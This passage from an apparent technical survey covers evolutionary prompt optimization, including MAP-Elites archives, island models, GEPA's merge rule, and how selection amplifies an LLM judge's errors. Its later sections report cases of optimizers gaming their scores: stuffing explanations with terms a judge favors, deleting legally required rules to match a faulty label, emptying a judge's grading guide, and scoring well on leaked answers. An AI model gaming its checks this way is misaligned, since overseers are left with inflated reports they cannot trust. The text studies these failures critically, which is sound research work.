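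These are calculations, not experiments, and they aren't a reason for the shop to go back to averages, which would discard B. The shop could grade each reply several times, or count every candidate within a point of the best grade as a leader. Repeated grading requires more judge calls, and the wider margin makes it harder to tell good candidates from adequate ones.

### Archives with one place per niche

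In per-case selection, the cases determine which differences matter. The designer can choose the differences instead, using a method from 2015 called MAP-Elites. It sorts candidates into a grid of niches and keeps the best one in each. *DéjàQ* (2026), which uses the method to evolve training questions, states the rule compactly. The program picks a candidate x from the archive and mutates it into x′. A function d determines the cell that x′ belongs in, and f gives its fitness. If y is the candidate already in that cell, x′ takes its place only if

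f(x′) > f(y)

and if the cell is empty, x′ moves in whatever its score. The shop might sort its *reply* prompts by the length and opening of the replies they produce. The numbers are judge scores.

| Typical reply | Opens with an apology | Opens with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 words | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| 60 to 120 words | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Over 120 words | 7.9 | empty |

A new prompt for long, apologetic replies that scores 8.1 replaces the one that scored 7.9, but not the one that scored 6.8, which is in a different cell. This separation is useful if the judge overrates long replies, because they compete only with one another. But the archive doesn't correct the judge's scores, so if the shop ends the search by choosing the highest-scoring prompt in the grid, it will still choose one for long replies.

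Xu and colleagues' workflow search, HyEvo, uses a grid of this kind, with one axis for the number of steps and the other for the share of steps that call a model. Without the grid, accuracy on validation problems levelled off at 78.99%, compared with 80.67% for the full system. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that variety matters, but the validation set is so small that the difference is probably only two problems. The grid also preserves variety only along its two axes. Two workflows with the same number of steps and the same share of model calls compete for one cell, even if they solve problems in different ways.

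Code can count words and steps, but it can't easily tell whether a reply is formal or friendly. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) used language models both to generate new texts and to answer plain-language questions about each text's quality and kind. The program used the model's probabilities for its answers to place the texts along each axis of variety.

The method used bins of unequal width because equal steps in probability did not correspond to equal changes in how the texts read. In the shop, replies with a 60% and a 90% probability of being "friendly" might sound almost the same, while those at 97% and 99.9% might differ noticeably. Using a judge for both tasks also means that its mistakes can affect the search in a second way. If it wrongly classifies a poor reply as a rare kind, the prompt that produced the reply may be placed in an empty cell without having to outscore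 another prompt.

### Islands, backtracking and novelty filters

Another option is to divide the population into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange candidates, so that one leader can't take over the whole population at once. HyEvo has two islands, and each copies its best workflows to the other every fifteen iterations. In one search, one island developed a format check, the other developed workflows that analyse a problem before solving it, and a later workflow used both.

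It matters how often islands exchange programs. In a circle-packing experiment, *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) found that frequent migration had effectively merged two islands into one population. Keeping groups apart is not enough, however. Another method in the same comparison kept two distinct groups, but one was stuck among low-scoring programs.

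Many systems exchange candidates on a fixed schedule, often replacing the weakest with copies of the strongest, which brings back the original problem of copying the leader. PACEvolve steps in only when progress slows. If s_t is the lowest error found by step t and r is the target, the progress at that step is

R_t = (s_{t−1} − s_t) / (s_{t−1} − r)

which is the share of the remaining gap that the step has closed. With a target of zero, a drop from 10 to 8 counts the same as a drop from 0.10 to 0.08. The program keeps a running average,

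m_t = β·m_{t−1} + (1 − β)·R_t

where β determines how slowly old progress fades. When m_t falls below a threshold, the island either returns to an earlier state and forgets what came after, or borrows from another island. Backtracking favours early states, before the search had committed itself to one idea.

On the equation task, Yan and colleagues ran each method ten times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average base-10 logarithm of the error was −6.11 for PACEvolve with two islands, −5.87 with one, and −5.40 for the best competing method. The typical error with two islands was about five times smaller than with the best competing method. Adding backtracking to the pruned history eliminated the worst runs but made the best ones slightly worse, because it interrupted searches that were going well. Letting islands borrow from one another reversed most of the decline in the best runs and improved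 the average.

PACEvolve's measure of progress would be less reliable with a judge that scores inconsistently. As the judge scores more candidates, the highest score so far will rise by chance even if quality doesn't change. The program would count these increases as progress and might not detect that the search had stalled.

PACEvolve also has a novelty filter, in which a model compares each new idea with those already recorded. If the model finds a match, the program files the proposal as a refinement of the old idea instead of a separate direction. If the model judges similarity well, the filter can match paraphrases such as "be concise" and "keep it short", which a filter based on wording would miss. A permanent list of failures keeps the search from retrying abandoned ideas.

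Making the proposals more random seems to help less. On the molecule task, Ran and colleagues tried higher temperatures, proposals that ignored the parents, web search, and two models working together. The optimizers generated more variety, but selection mostly didn't keep it, and 48 of 65 runs still showed at least some evidence of collapse. With most of these changes, the average best score rose from 4.03 to between 4.05 and 4.17, while the best known molecule scores 4.70.

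Giving the model a better idea did not reliably help either. When the optimizer was told from the start the design principle behind the best known molecules, DeepSeek V4 Flash matched the record, but Qwen3.5 did slightly worse than without the hint. In kernel search, a general warning against settling too early made the resulting kernels 17% faster on average, whereas naming the experts' strategy made them about 17% slower. The models could adopt the strategy but not write a fast version of it.

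### When variety is a cost

Some populations converge because they have found a good answer. Ran and colleagues included a small network problem whose best solution they knew from exhaustive search, and all five optimizer and model combinations came within 5% of it on average. On an easier kernel, all 25 runs produced code that ran in less than half the time of the experts' version, and 24 of them ended with at most two effective routes. More variety would have gained little in the network search, and there is no sign that low variety hurt the narrow kernel searches.

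Variety can also hinder steady improvement. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, searches whose good candidates were spread over several distant regions were less likely to set new records. This is compatible with the GEPA comparison, which changed how parents were chosen, whereas the optimizer study changed the model that wrote the children. A search could benefit from keeping different parents and still do best with modest changes to each.

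Keeping different parents also divides the budget. In the shop, each accepted GEPA child uses 26 rollouts, so 520 rollouts allow at most twenty. A single family could accumulate twenty improvements, while five families would get four each. If any of the families could fix the same faults, the four extra families mostly repeat work. Keeping them is worthwhile when the leading family has a fault that small changes can't fix, such as a workflow that never retrieves the guarantee terms, and another family doesn't have that fault.

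## When does merging two good candidates help?

The shop can deploy only one pipeline, so it can use improvements from two separate families only if one candidate has both. A merge is an attempt to combine them in one step. It works best when one parent has improved at labeling tickets and the other at writing replies. But it can also join prompts that have never run together.

### Blending texts and exchanging modules

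EvoPrompt's crossover, introduced in 2023, blends two parent prompts into one. How it chose the parents made little difference. Guo and colleagues found that drawing parents in proportion to their scores gave 49.91% on film reviews, compared with 48.67% for random draws. On text simplification, the two methods differed by 0.11 points. Their main experiments never removed crossover, so it is unclear how much of EvoPrompt's success came from combining prompts and how much from rewriting them.

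*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) describes a newer method that gives the model more information to work with. The program averages each prompt's reward over several attempts at each problem and lists the problems on which each prompt did best. In the shop, the list might show that one *reply* prompt does best on refunds and another on lost parcels. A model then edits the top prompt to add the strengths of the others. The method already runs these attempts to train the underlying model, so the comparison needs no extra attempts.

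The alternative, which GEPA uses, is to exchange whole modules without changing their wording. The program copies one parent's *classify* prompt and the other's *reply* prompt into a new candidate. This takes no model call, and every prompt in the child has already run in some pipeline.

### GEPA's merge rule

GEPA records the parents of every candidate, so it can trace two candidates back to a common ancestor. A merge has five steps.

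1. Draw two candidates from the per-case Pareto front. Skip the pair if one descends from the other.
2. Find a common ancestor. Skip it if its average score is higher than either descendant's, or if the program has already tried this combination.
3. Check that at least one module still has the ancestor's prompt in one descendant and a new prompt in the other.
4. Copy the ancestor and go through its modules. If only one descendant has changed a prompt, use the changed version. If both have changed it in different ways, use the version from the descendant with the higher average. If they have the same prompt, use that.
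5. Run the child on a sample of the selection cases. If it beats both parents there, run it on all the selection cases and add it to the pool.

Agrawal and colleagues allowed at most five merges in a run. They describe suitable parents as having improved separate sets of prompts, but their pseudocode requires only one module of the kind in step 3, so two parents can conflict on every other module and still qualify. *gepa 0.1.0*, a Rust version of GEPA documented on Docs.rs, has the same looser condition.

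Suppose the shop's starting version, A, has two descendants, G and H. G has improved module 1, H has improved module 3, and both have changed module 2.

| Module | A (average 6.1) | G (average 7.2) | H (average 7.6) | Merged child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. *Classify* | Three labels | Adds the label "guarantee" | Same as A | G's prompt |
| 2. *Retrieve* | One-sentence prompt | Searches by product type and label | Has a search rule for each of the three original labels | H's prompt |
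| 3. *Reply* | One-sentence prompt | Same as A | Requires a concrete next step | H's prompt |

Neither parent descends from the other, both score higher than A, and *classify* meets the condition in step 3. The child takes *classify* from G and *reply* from H. It also takes *retrieve* from H, because H has the higher average. But that average measures the whole pipeline, so H may lead only because of its *reply* prompt, and G's *retrieve* prompt could be better.

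### Why good modules can fail together

G's *classify* prompt can now return "guarantee", but H's *retrieve* prompt has no rule for that label. The child may search for the wrong articles on guarantee tickets, although both prompts worked well in their original pipelines. The merge replaced G's *retrieve* prompt, which had evolved alongside the new label.

Modules can also duplicate each other. If G's *retrieve* prompt translates model names into product types, and H's *classify* prompt does the same, a child with both gains little over either parent. The overlapping advice in the evolved banking agents probably had the same effect.

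Some evidence suggests that such interactions are often small. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of prompts for different agents in 18,000 evaluations and found no significant interactions. All the F values were below 1, so the interactions explained no more variation than noise would. If that holds generally, exchanging modules is fairly safe. But in the same paper, 49% of 72 optimization runs on Claude Haiku scored below the unoptimized prompt, and when changing one prompt helps so little, an interaction between two is hard to detect. The result also doesn't rule out specific conflicts like the missing label, which would affect only a few tickets.

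A search can avoid the problem by keeping both candidates intact. *C-Evolve* (2025) evolves a group of pipelines, runs all of them on each case, and has a model draw a consensus from their outputs. The shop could run G and H on every ticket and combine the two replies. G's label and search rule would stay together, but the shop would pay for two pipelines and an extra model call on every ticket.

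### GEPA's results with and without merging

Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA with merging on two models, using each benchmark's own metric. The table gives held-out scores without and with merging.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 mini | Change | Qwen3-8B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 69.00 → 65.67 | −3.33 | 62.33 → 64.33 | +2.00 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 52.72 → 55.95 | +3.23 | 38.61 → 28.23 | −10.38 |
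| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 51.67 → 56.67 | +5.00 | 52.33 → 51.67 | −0.66 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 94.47 → 96.46 | +1.99 | 91.85 → 86.26 | −5.59 |
| AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 59.33 → 59.33 | 0 | 32.00 → 32.00 | 0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 64.13 → 64.13 | 0 | 51.95 → 51.95 | 0 |
| Average | 65.22 → 66.36 | +1.14 | 54.85 → 52.40 | −2.45 |

The mathematics pipelines have only one module, so merging has nothing to exchange. Over the other four benchmarks, merging gained 1.7 points with GPT-4.1 mini and lost 3.7 with Qwen3-8B. On IFBench, it left Qwen3-8B well below the starting prompts' score of 36.90.

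Agrawal and colleagues blame the settings, since they used the same merge schedule for both models. They expect merging to work best once the search has produced strong, distinct families of candidates, but they did not test this. *GEPA in depth*, the documentation for GEPA in the DSPy software library, nevertheless lists merging as on by default and describes it as "Worth keeping on for most runs."

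### Nine ways to merge

In *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, a Harvard study, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether better settings would help. They kept HotpotQA, HoVer and IFBench and added two more sets of multi-step questions, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They used the same two models, with Qwen3-8B's thinking mode turned off, and measured results on 300 held-out cases. They tested nine settings, pairing each of three rules for when to merge with each of three rules for conflicts.

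| When merging may start | What happens if both parents changed a module |
|---|---|
| After the first successful mutation (GEPA's default) | Take the higher scorer's prompt (GEPA's default) |
| After three rounds of mutation without improvement | Join both prompts end to end |
| After a third of the budget | Have a model write one prompt from both |

For each of the ten pairs of model and dataset, at least one merge setting beat GEPA run without merging. Six different settings performed best on at least one pair, but the default rarely did. Merging only after progress stalled was the best timing in 16 of 30 comparisons and produced the largest single gain, 6.34 points.

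Three of the 90 results were at least 20 points below the run without merging, and the worst was 35.67 points below. In the IFBench failure, the search had joined conflicting prompts end to end, which lengthens a prompt by about 60% per merge on average. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may overload a small model. They suggest that the two failures on 2WikiMultiHopQA occurred because merging paired a well-developed prompt in one module with a barely changed one in another.

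These explanations are plausible, but the evidence is thin. Reruns of the failed Qwen3-8B settings with two other random seeds (numbers that determine a program's random choices) scored within a few points of the runs without merging. The explanation for 2WikiMultiHopQA has a further problem. GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the selection cases, so a child with badly matched modules should score below its parents and never be returned. More likely, the searches with merging missed an improvement that the searches without it found, perhaps because merging had changed their course.

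Merging may not have caused the failures. None of the 29 runs without merging failed so badly. But if one run in thirty failed that badly for reasons unrelated to merging, 29 runs would include no such failure about 37% of the time.

### Random variation and the best of nine

The runs without merging show how much GEPA's results vary by chance. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the held-out score over three seeds (two for GPT-4.1 mini on 2WikiMultiHopQA). It also gives the correlation between selection and held-out scores across the best candidates from the ten searches, nine with merging and one without.

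| Dataset | GPT-4.1 mini: score | Correlation | Qwen3-8B: score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 58.2 ± 4.0 | 0.71 | 51.9 ± 4.0 | 0.89 |
| IFBench | 49.6 ± 0.8 | 0.00 | 34.4 ± 2.2 | −0.01 |
| HoVer | 46.2 ± 2.1 | 0.63 | 44.4 ± 3.0 | −0.06 |
| MuSiQue | 48.1 ± 4.7 | 0.83 | 47.2 ± 5.1 | 0.40 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 83.5 ± 0.2 | 0.98 | 82.6 ± 2.2 | 0.99 |

On the noisier tasks, changing the seed moves the score by about 3 to 5 points, and the difference between two runs varies even more. Agrawal and colleagues reported changes of −3.33 and +2.00 points on HotpotQA, which are therefore well within the noise. The loss of 10.38 points on IFBench is less likely to be noise, since Qwen3-8B's score varied by only 2.2 points there.

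Random variation also weakens the finding that some merge setting always beat no merging. Suppose merging had no effect, so that the ten scores for each model and dataset differed only by luck. One of the nine merge settings would still score highest 90% of the time, and this would happen for all ten model-dataset pairs about 35% of the time. If the scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of the nine settings would beat the run without merging by about 6 points on average, compared with the study's largest gain of 6.34.

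The comparison uses the same held-out cases to choose the best of nine settings and to score it. A fair test would choose the setting on other cases and then score it once on the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues are aware of the problem and do not recommend any one of the nine settings. On several tasks, the best setting for Qwen3-8B changed with the seed.

On IFBench, choosing the setting on the selection cases would not have helped either, because those scores had no relation to the held-out scores. The likely reason is that Agrawal and colleagues built the task with held-out cases that use kinds of instruction not found in the selection cases, so a prompt can improve on the familiar kinds without improving on the new ones. The very high correlations on 2WikiMultiHopQA may be misleading, because one search that failed on both sets of cases would be enough to produce them.

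### Choosing which candidates to merge

Reading the prompts doesn't reveal which merges will pass GEPA's test. Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers to tell 213 accepted merges from 52 rejected ones using 16 features of the prompts, including their overlap in wording, their similarity in meaning and a model's scores for them. They measured the classifiers by AUC, the chance of ranking a random accepted merge above a random rejected one. The best classifier reached 0.58, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Using scores from the test sample gave 0.987, but only because GEPA uses those scores to decide. The test is also noisy, so even a perfect judge of prompt quality would sometimes mispredict the result.

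Accepted merges also did little to raise scores directly. On Qwen3-8B, reflective mutation raised the average selection score about ten times as much per step as merging did. On GPT-4.1 mini, the average merge slightly lowered the score on all five datasets, even though each accepted child had beaten both parents on the test sample. Many of those children probably won by luck. Zhao and colleagues suggest that merges may still help by giving later mutations a better starting point, but they did not test this separately.

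A more cautious merge rule applies only after a quarter of the budget is gone and progress has stalled. It skips weak parents and pairs whose changes are concentrated in a few modules. Among the remaining pairs, it prefers parents that succeed on different cases. Suppose G passes tickets 1 to 14 of the shop's twenty, and H passes 5 to 18. Their results differ on eight tickets, or 40%, and a perfect merge would pass eighteen. If both passed the same fourteen, a merge would have no complementary successes to combine. When the parents' results differ on more than 30% of cases, or a parent's prompt is very long, a model writes one prompt from each conflicting pair of prompts. Otherwise the rule follows GEPA's default.

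Over two or three seeds per task, this rule changed the held-out score by +0.2 to +3.2 points on GPT-4.1 mini, depending on the dataset, and by −4.2 to +2.4 on Qwen3-8B. The averages are about +1.4 and −0.3, so the rule at least seems to avoid most of the harm on the smaller model. Its worst run lost 10 points. These results are better evidence than the best of nine because the rule was the same in every run, although its design drew on results from the same datasets. None of its 29 runs lost 20 points, but, as with the runs without merging, that is too few to show that it prevents rare failures.

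### Merging when a judge gives the scores

Zhao and colleagues used programmatic metrics throughout, so their results do not show how merging would work with the shop's judge. The acceptance test would probably be less reliable with that judge. If a child and its two parents are equally good, noise in the grades will put the child first about one time in three. Pass-or-fail scores from code often produce ties, and GEPA rejects a merge that only ties. Averages of an erratic judge's grades tie less often, so more merges that bring no improvement would be accepted.

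A biased judge creates a more serious problem. Suppose it favours long replies. G may have gained points because its *retrieve* prompt fetches more articles for the reply to discuss, and H because its *reply* prompt asks for more detail. A child with both changes could outscore its parents by writing even longer replies, and it would pass the acceptance test because the same judge grades the sample.

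The judge's comments could improve the choice between conflicting prompts. By default, GEPA chooses by the average score for the whole pipeline, but a judge that also reads the search queries could compare the two *retrieve* prompts themselves. DSPy already lets a metric return separate feedback for each module, though GEPA uses it for mutation, not merging. The shop could try this comparison on the tickets where G and H retrieved different articles before paying to run the merged child on all twenty.

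## What does selection do to the judge's errors?

The judge's errors can determine which candidate wins at every step of a search, not only in a merge. A candidate may score highly because its work is good, because the judge overrates that kind of work, or by luck. All three usually contribute to the winner's score.

### Three parts of a score

The observed score of candidate i is the sum of three terms:

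sᵢ = qᵢ + bᵢ + eᵢ

Here qᵢ is true quality, the average score a faultless judge would give the candidate over all the tickets the shop might receive. The systematic error bᵢ is the average amount by which the shop's own judge overrates or underrates that candidate's replies. The random error eᵢ is due to chance, since the selection tickets may happen to suit the candidate, or a judge with inconsistent scoring may happen to score its replies too high.

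Selection depends only on differences between candidates' scores, so a judge that adds a point to every reply still ranks the candidates as a faultless judge would. Adding a point only to long replies changes which candidates survive.

### How lucky is the winner?

Suppose the judge marks each reply as a pass or a fail on 50 selection tickets. Ten candidates all have a true pass rate of 70%, and the judge makes no systematic errors. The standard error of each candidate's measured pass rate is

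√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a hundred lies 2.51 above it. The best of the ten candidates will therefore appear to pass about 80% of tickets, and the best of a hundred about 86%, although none is better than the others.

The effect of selection on the judge's errors depends on how many candidates the search has scored in total. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) calls the harm from selecting on a faulty score the "overfitting tax", and points out that spreading a budget over more generations need not reduce it. Ten generations of ten new candidates provide about as many chances for a lucky score as one generation of a hundred.

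### How much of the gain is real?

Real candidates differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually deserved. Suppose that true quality varies between candidates with a standard deviation of 2 points, the judge's systematic error with one of 1.5, and random error with one of 6.5. If the three terms are independent and normally distributed, the real share of any lead over the average is

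share = 2² / (2² + 1.5² + 6.5²) = 4 / 48.5 ≈ 8%

This is the slope of the best prediction of quality from the score. The slope equals the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is the variance of quality, 4, because the errors are independent of quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the same formula for a true reward with independent noise added. The formula applies to the winner because the program selects the winner using only the scores.

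With ten times as many tickets, the random variance falls to a tenth. The table breaks down the average lead of the best of ten candidates by source, in rounded percentage points.

| Selection tickets | Apparent lead | Real quality | Systematic error | Luck | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 8% |
| 500 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Unlimited | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0 | 64% |

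More tickets make the search better at finding good candidates, but also better at finding candidates the judge overrates. The contribution from systematic error rises from 0.5 to 1.4 points, in constant proportion to the real gain. If the scores had no error, the best of ten would be 3.1 points above average. The search gets 29% of that improvement with 50 tickets, 62% with 500 and 80% with an unlimited number.

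Adding more candidates helps much less. When candidates are scored on 50 tickets, the best of a hundred has an apparent lead of 17.5 points, of which only 1.4 are real. Having ten times as many candidates adds nearly seven points to the apparent lead and about half a point to the real one.

In this calculation, if the same judge grades the best of ten on new, held-out tickets, the 9.3 points of luck disappear on average and the lead shrinks from 10.7 to 1.4 points. But 0.5 of those 1.4 points still come from the judge's systematic error, which held-out tickets can't detect when the same judge grades them.

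The spreads of 2 and 1.5 points are illustrative, and several of the assumptions will be wrong in practice. If all candidates face the same tickets, some of the luck cancels because a ticket that every candidate would fail affects them all equally, so the random error may be well below 6.5 points. The calculation treats candidates as independent draws, but an evolutionary search creates new candidates from earlier winners. If the judge's comments also guide the mutations, each generation may contain more of what the judge overrates, and the real share could fall below 64% even with unlimited tickets.

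Systematic error may also be related to quality. If ρ is the correlation between them, selection lowers quality on average when

ρ < −σ_q / σ_b

where σ_q and σ_b are the standard deviations of quality and systematic error. With values of 2 and 1.5 this is impossible, because no correlation can be below −1. But if the systematic error had a standard deviation of 4, a correlation below −0.5 would be enough. The shop could reach that point if its candidates differed greatly in length and the longest replies, which the judge overrates most, were also the least useful.

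### Errors that come from ignorance

A judge can be consistently wrong without preferring any style. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models a judge that has no answer key, rubric or outside evidence, on questions with a single correct answer. To grade an answer, the judge must first work out its own, which is correct with probability c, and its verdict then depends on whether the two agree. When its own answer is wrong, it tends to reject correct answers and approve any that repeat its mistake.

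In the shop, a judge that mistakes the BrewPro 300 for a coffee machine would approve a reply about descaling it. Grading the reply ten times won't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. The model assumes that the judge and the candidate make mistakes independently. If both use the same underlying language model, they will probably share some mistakes, and the judge will approve more wrong answers than the model predicts. A rubric or a simple check makes the judge's task easier, so the argument is weaker for a judge that can read the right help article.

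### When more selection makes the result worse

Gao and colleagues measured what happens under stronger selection, though not for evolved prompts. They studied reward models, which are models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human labels are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model with six billion parameters took the place of people. Its preferences served as training data for smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters. A language model then wrote n answers to a prompt, and a small reward model picked one. The gold model's score for that answer followed the curve

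R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The gold score rises until d reaches α/2β and then falls, even as the small model's own score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve on up to 1,000 answers and then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000.

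Independent noise can't explain the fall, because in the earlier calculation it reduces the real gain but never makes it negative. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the small model was trained to score. If longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after length stops helping. Larger reward models and more training comparisons led to better gold scores.

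For best-of-n selection, d grows slowly, from 1.2 at ten answers to 1.9 at a hundred and 3.2 at 60,000. The shop will never test thousands of prompts, but each generation of an evolutionary search starts from the winners of the last, so a few hundred candidates may move much further from the starting prompt than the best of a few hundred independent variants would. Gao and colleagues found that optimization methods differ in how they use up this distance, so the shop cannot use their curve to find a safe number of generations. Their gold standard was also a model, so the curve does not include any errors that model makes about people's preferences.

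In a recent extension of this work, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the possible gain depends on the amount of training data. They prove that, under simplified assumptions, it can be at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the amount of optimization allowed, M is the number of human or gold comparisons, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The second limit has a simple explanation. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. The search can do no better than find the best of the relevant responses among those 2M, and the best of N normal draws is at most about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average.

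The limit rises very slowly with more data. If every response is relevant to every prompt, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by 38%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a law of this form explained 97 to 99% of the variation in results. The shop's judge is a general model following written instructions, so it has no M to put into the formula. But the shop could face a similar limit, because extra search can't make up for the judge's missing information about kettles.

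### Judge scores over repeated rounds

No one seems to have published an equivalent of Gao and colleagues' curve for evolved prompts, with judge scores and independent scores recorded over many generations. The closest recent experiment, in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026), revises outputs rather than prompts. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted pictures of tables into HTML. The same model then judged each version without seeing the correct table, and its list of errors guided the next revision, for seven revisions in all. Code measured how closely each version matched the correct table, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the loop never used that measurement.

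On a set of financial tables, average similarity fell from 0.792 for the first version to 0.772 for the last, and 44% of that drop came at the first revision. On a more varied set of documents, it hardly changed. The next table shows how much each way of choosing among the eight versions changed average similarity, compared with always keeping the first.

| Version chosen | Financial tables | Varied documents |
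|---|---|---|
| Highest judge score, ties broken at random | −0.014 | +0.006 |
| At random | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Always the last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| The best, according to the correct table | +0.019 | +0.026 |

Better versions existed in both sets, but the judge rarely identified them. On the financial tables it did no better than random choice, and on the other documents it achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement. Ties were part of the problem, since the judge gave both versions the same score in between 37.5% and 49.1% of the pairs where the versions differed.

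In a control experiment, Kim removed the judge's comments and asked the model only for an improved version. On the 99 tables that both runs completed, quality fell as much as it had with the comments. The model often damaged tables when told to improve them, whatever the judge had said. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the judge was too imprecise to select good versions than that the search had learned to exploit it.

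Kim also summarizes three related studies. In one, Landesberg (2026) found that a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with quality across all answers, but choosing the highest-scoring of several answers to the same prompt achieved only 21% of the possible improvement. The judge often gave these answers equal scores or ranked them poorly. Comparing them in pairs raised the figure to 61%. The same difficulty arises in the later rounds of an evolutionary search, when the candidates are closely related.

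The other two come closer to the pattern that Gao and colleagues found. Zhou (2026) trained a model against a judge with no answer key, and the judge passed more and more answers while their accuracy stagnated. Pan and colleagues (2024) had a model revise essays using its own evaluations, and its scores drifted from those of human readers. MADE's judge supplied part of the final evidence, so these results make the optimistic case for MADE harder to accept without independent scores. But training and essay revision differ from evolving a prompt, so these studies can't show how quickly the same thing would happen in the shop.

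### Failures in a production loop

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running automatic prompt improvement in production, on ten sets of test cases covering contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. In the main loop, one model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change to the prompt, and a third reviews it. The program then reruns the training cases and keeps the change if the pass rate has not fallen. The search therefore keeps one prompt at a time rather than a population. A second, simpler loop improves judges' prompts by comparing the judges' scores with reference scores.

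In the clearest case of judge exploitation, the judge compared an agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. According to Wahi, the agent became no more precise at finding defects. The two percentages don't both correspond to whole numbers of cases in any of the test sets, so they probably come from different subsets. This makes the exact size of the increase uncertain, but the mechanism is plausible.

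In another case the search optimized for a faulty label. A program converted reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular piece of text, and it marked a clause as compliant whenever that text was missing, even if the reviewer described a violation. One agreement lacked legally required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported this but lost the point because the judge compared its report with the wrong label. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised agreement with the label but made the agent worse at its job.

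A third failure occurred in the loop that improves judges, where code computed the fitness as the average distance from the reference scores. The optimizer replaced a judge's entire grading guide with a placeholder. The broken judge returned text that the program couldn't read, so the program silently assigned a score of 3 out of 5 to everything. The original judge gave too many 4s and 5s, and the constant 3 was closer to the reference scores on average. The average distance fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program selected the placeholder as the winner, and it remained the winner until a person noticed.

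For example, if people score three programs 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge scores them 4, 5 and 5, the judge's average error is 1.67. Scoring every program 3 would reduce the average error to 0.67 but wouldn't show which program is best.

Answers also leaked into the test environment in some early runs. One agent had a reported pass rate of 100% in those runs but passed 68.1% of the same cases under clean conditions.

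These failures have different causes, and a better judge would have prevented only the first.

| Failure | Source of the false score | Would a faultless judge have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations full of favored terms | The judge | Yes |
| Deleted tax rules | A wrong label | Not if it still had to follow the label |
| Empty grading guide | The program that read the scores | No |
| Leaked answers | The test environment | No |

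Wahi classes the first failure as reward hacking, along with the leaked answers, but for choosing a remedy it belongs with the judge's other errors. In one of those, a judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge also praised the library's error handling as defensive. Another judge failed an agent for reporting an illegal three-year contract term, rather than a stray semicolon, as the main problem in a clause. An optimizer using that second verdict would push agents toward looking for punctuation errors.

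Wahi argues that a search selects for such errors rather than averaging them out, because getting a high score from the judge is often easier than doing the task. The three main cases fit that description and are good evidence that these failures can occur in practice. They don't show how common the failures are, since Wahi recorded them as they came up in other work. The study has one author and uses two tiers of a single model family. The test sets contain 9 to 100 cases, most of them fewer than 20, and each pass rate comes from one run. The systems are private, so nobody else can check the examples.

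### Prompts evolved for a lenient and a strict judge

One way to look for exploitation is to score the evolved prompt with a different judge. If the gain comes from preferences peculiar to the first judge, it should disappear under the second. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Swiss law exam questions in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*.

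The experiment used ProTeGi, in which a model criticizes a prompt's failures and then edits the prompt to address them. Each search ran for six rounds and kept only the best prompt after each round. Sixty questions were used to find failures, 240 were used to choose which prompt to keep, and 2,541 were held out for the final test. Judges scored the answers at every stage. One search used a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and another used a stricter one, DeepSeek-V3. The table shows the gain over the original prompt in percentage points, as scored by the judge that guided the search and by the other judge.

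| Model answering the questions | Lenient search, lenient judge | Lenient search, strict judge | Strict search, strict judge | Strict search, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.45 | +7.17 | +3.40 | +2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.20 | +3.50 | +2.79 | +1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6.51 | +3.92 | +4.72 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.74 | +12.06 | +5.97 | +5.77 |
| Average | +5.73 | +6.66 | +4.22 | +3.07 |

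Every prompt's score improved under both judges, so the gains did not come only from one judge's quirks. For three of the four models, the prompts found with the lenient judge even scored higher under the strict judge than those found with the strict judge.

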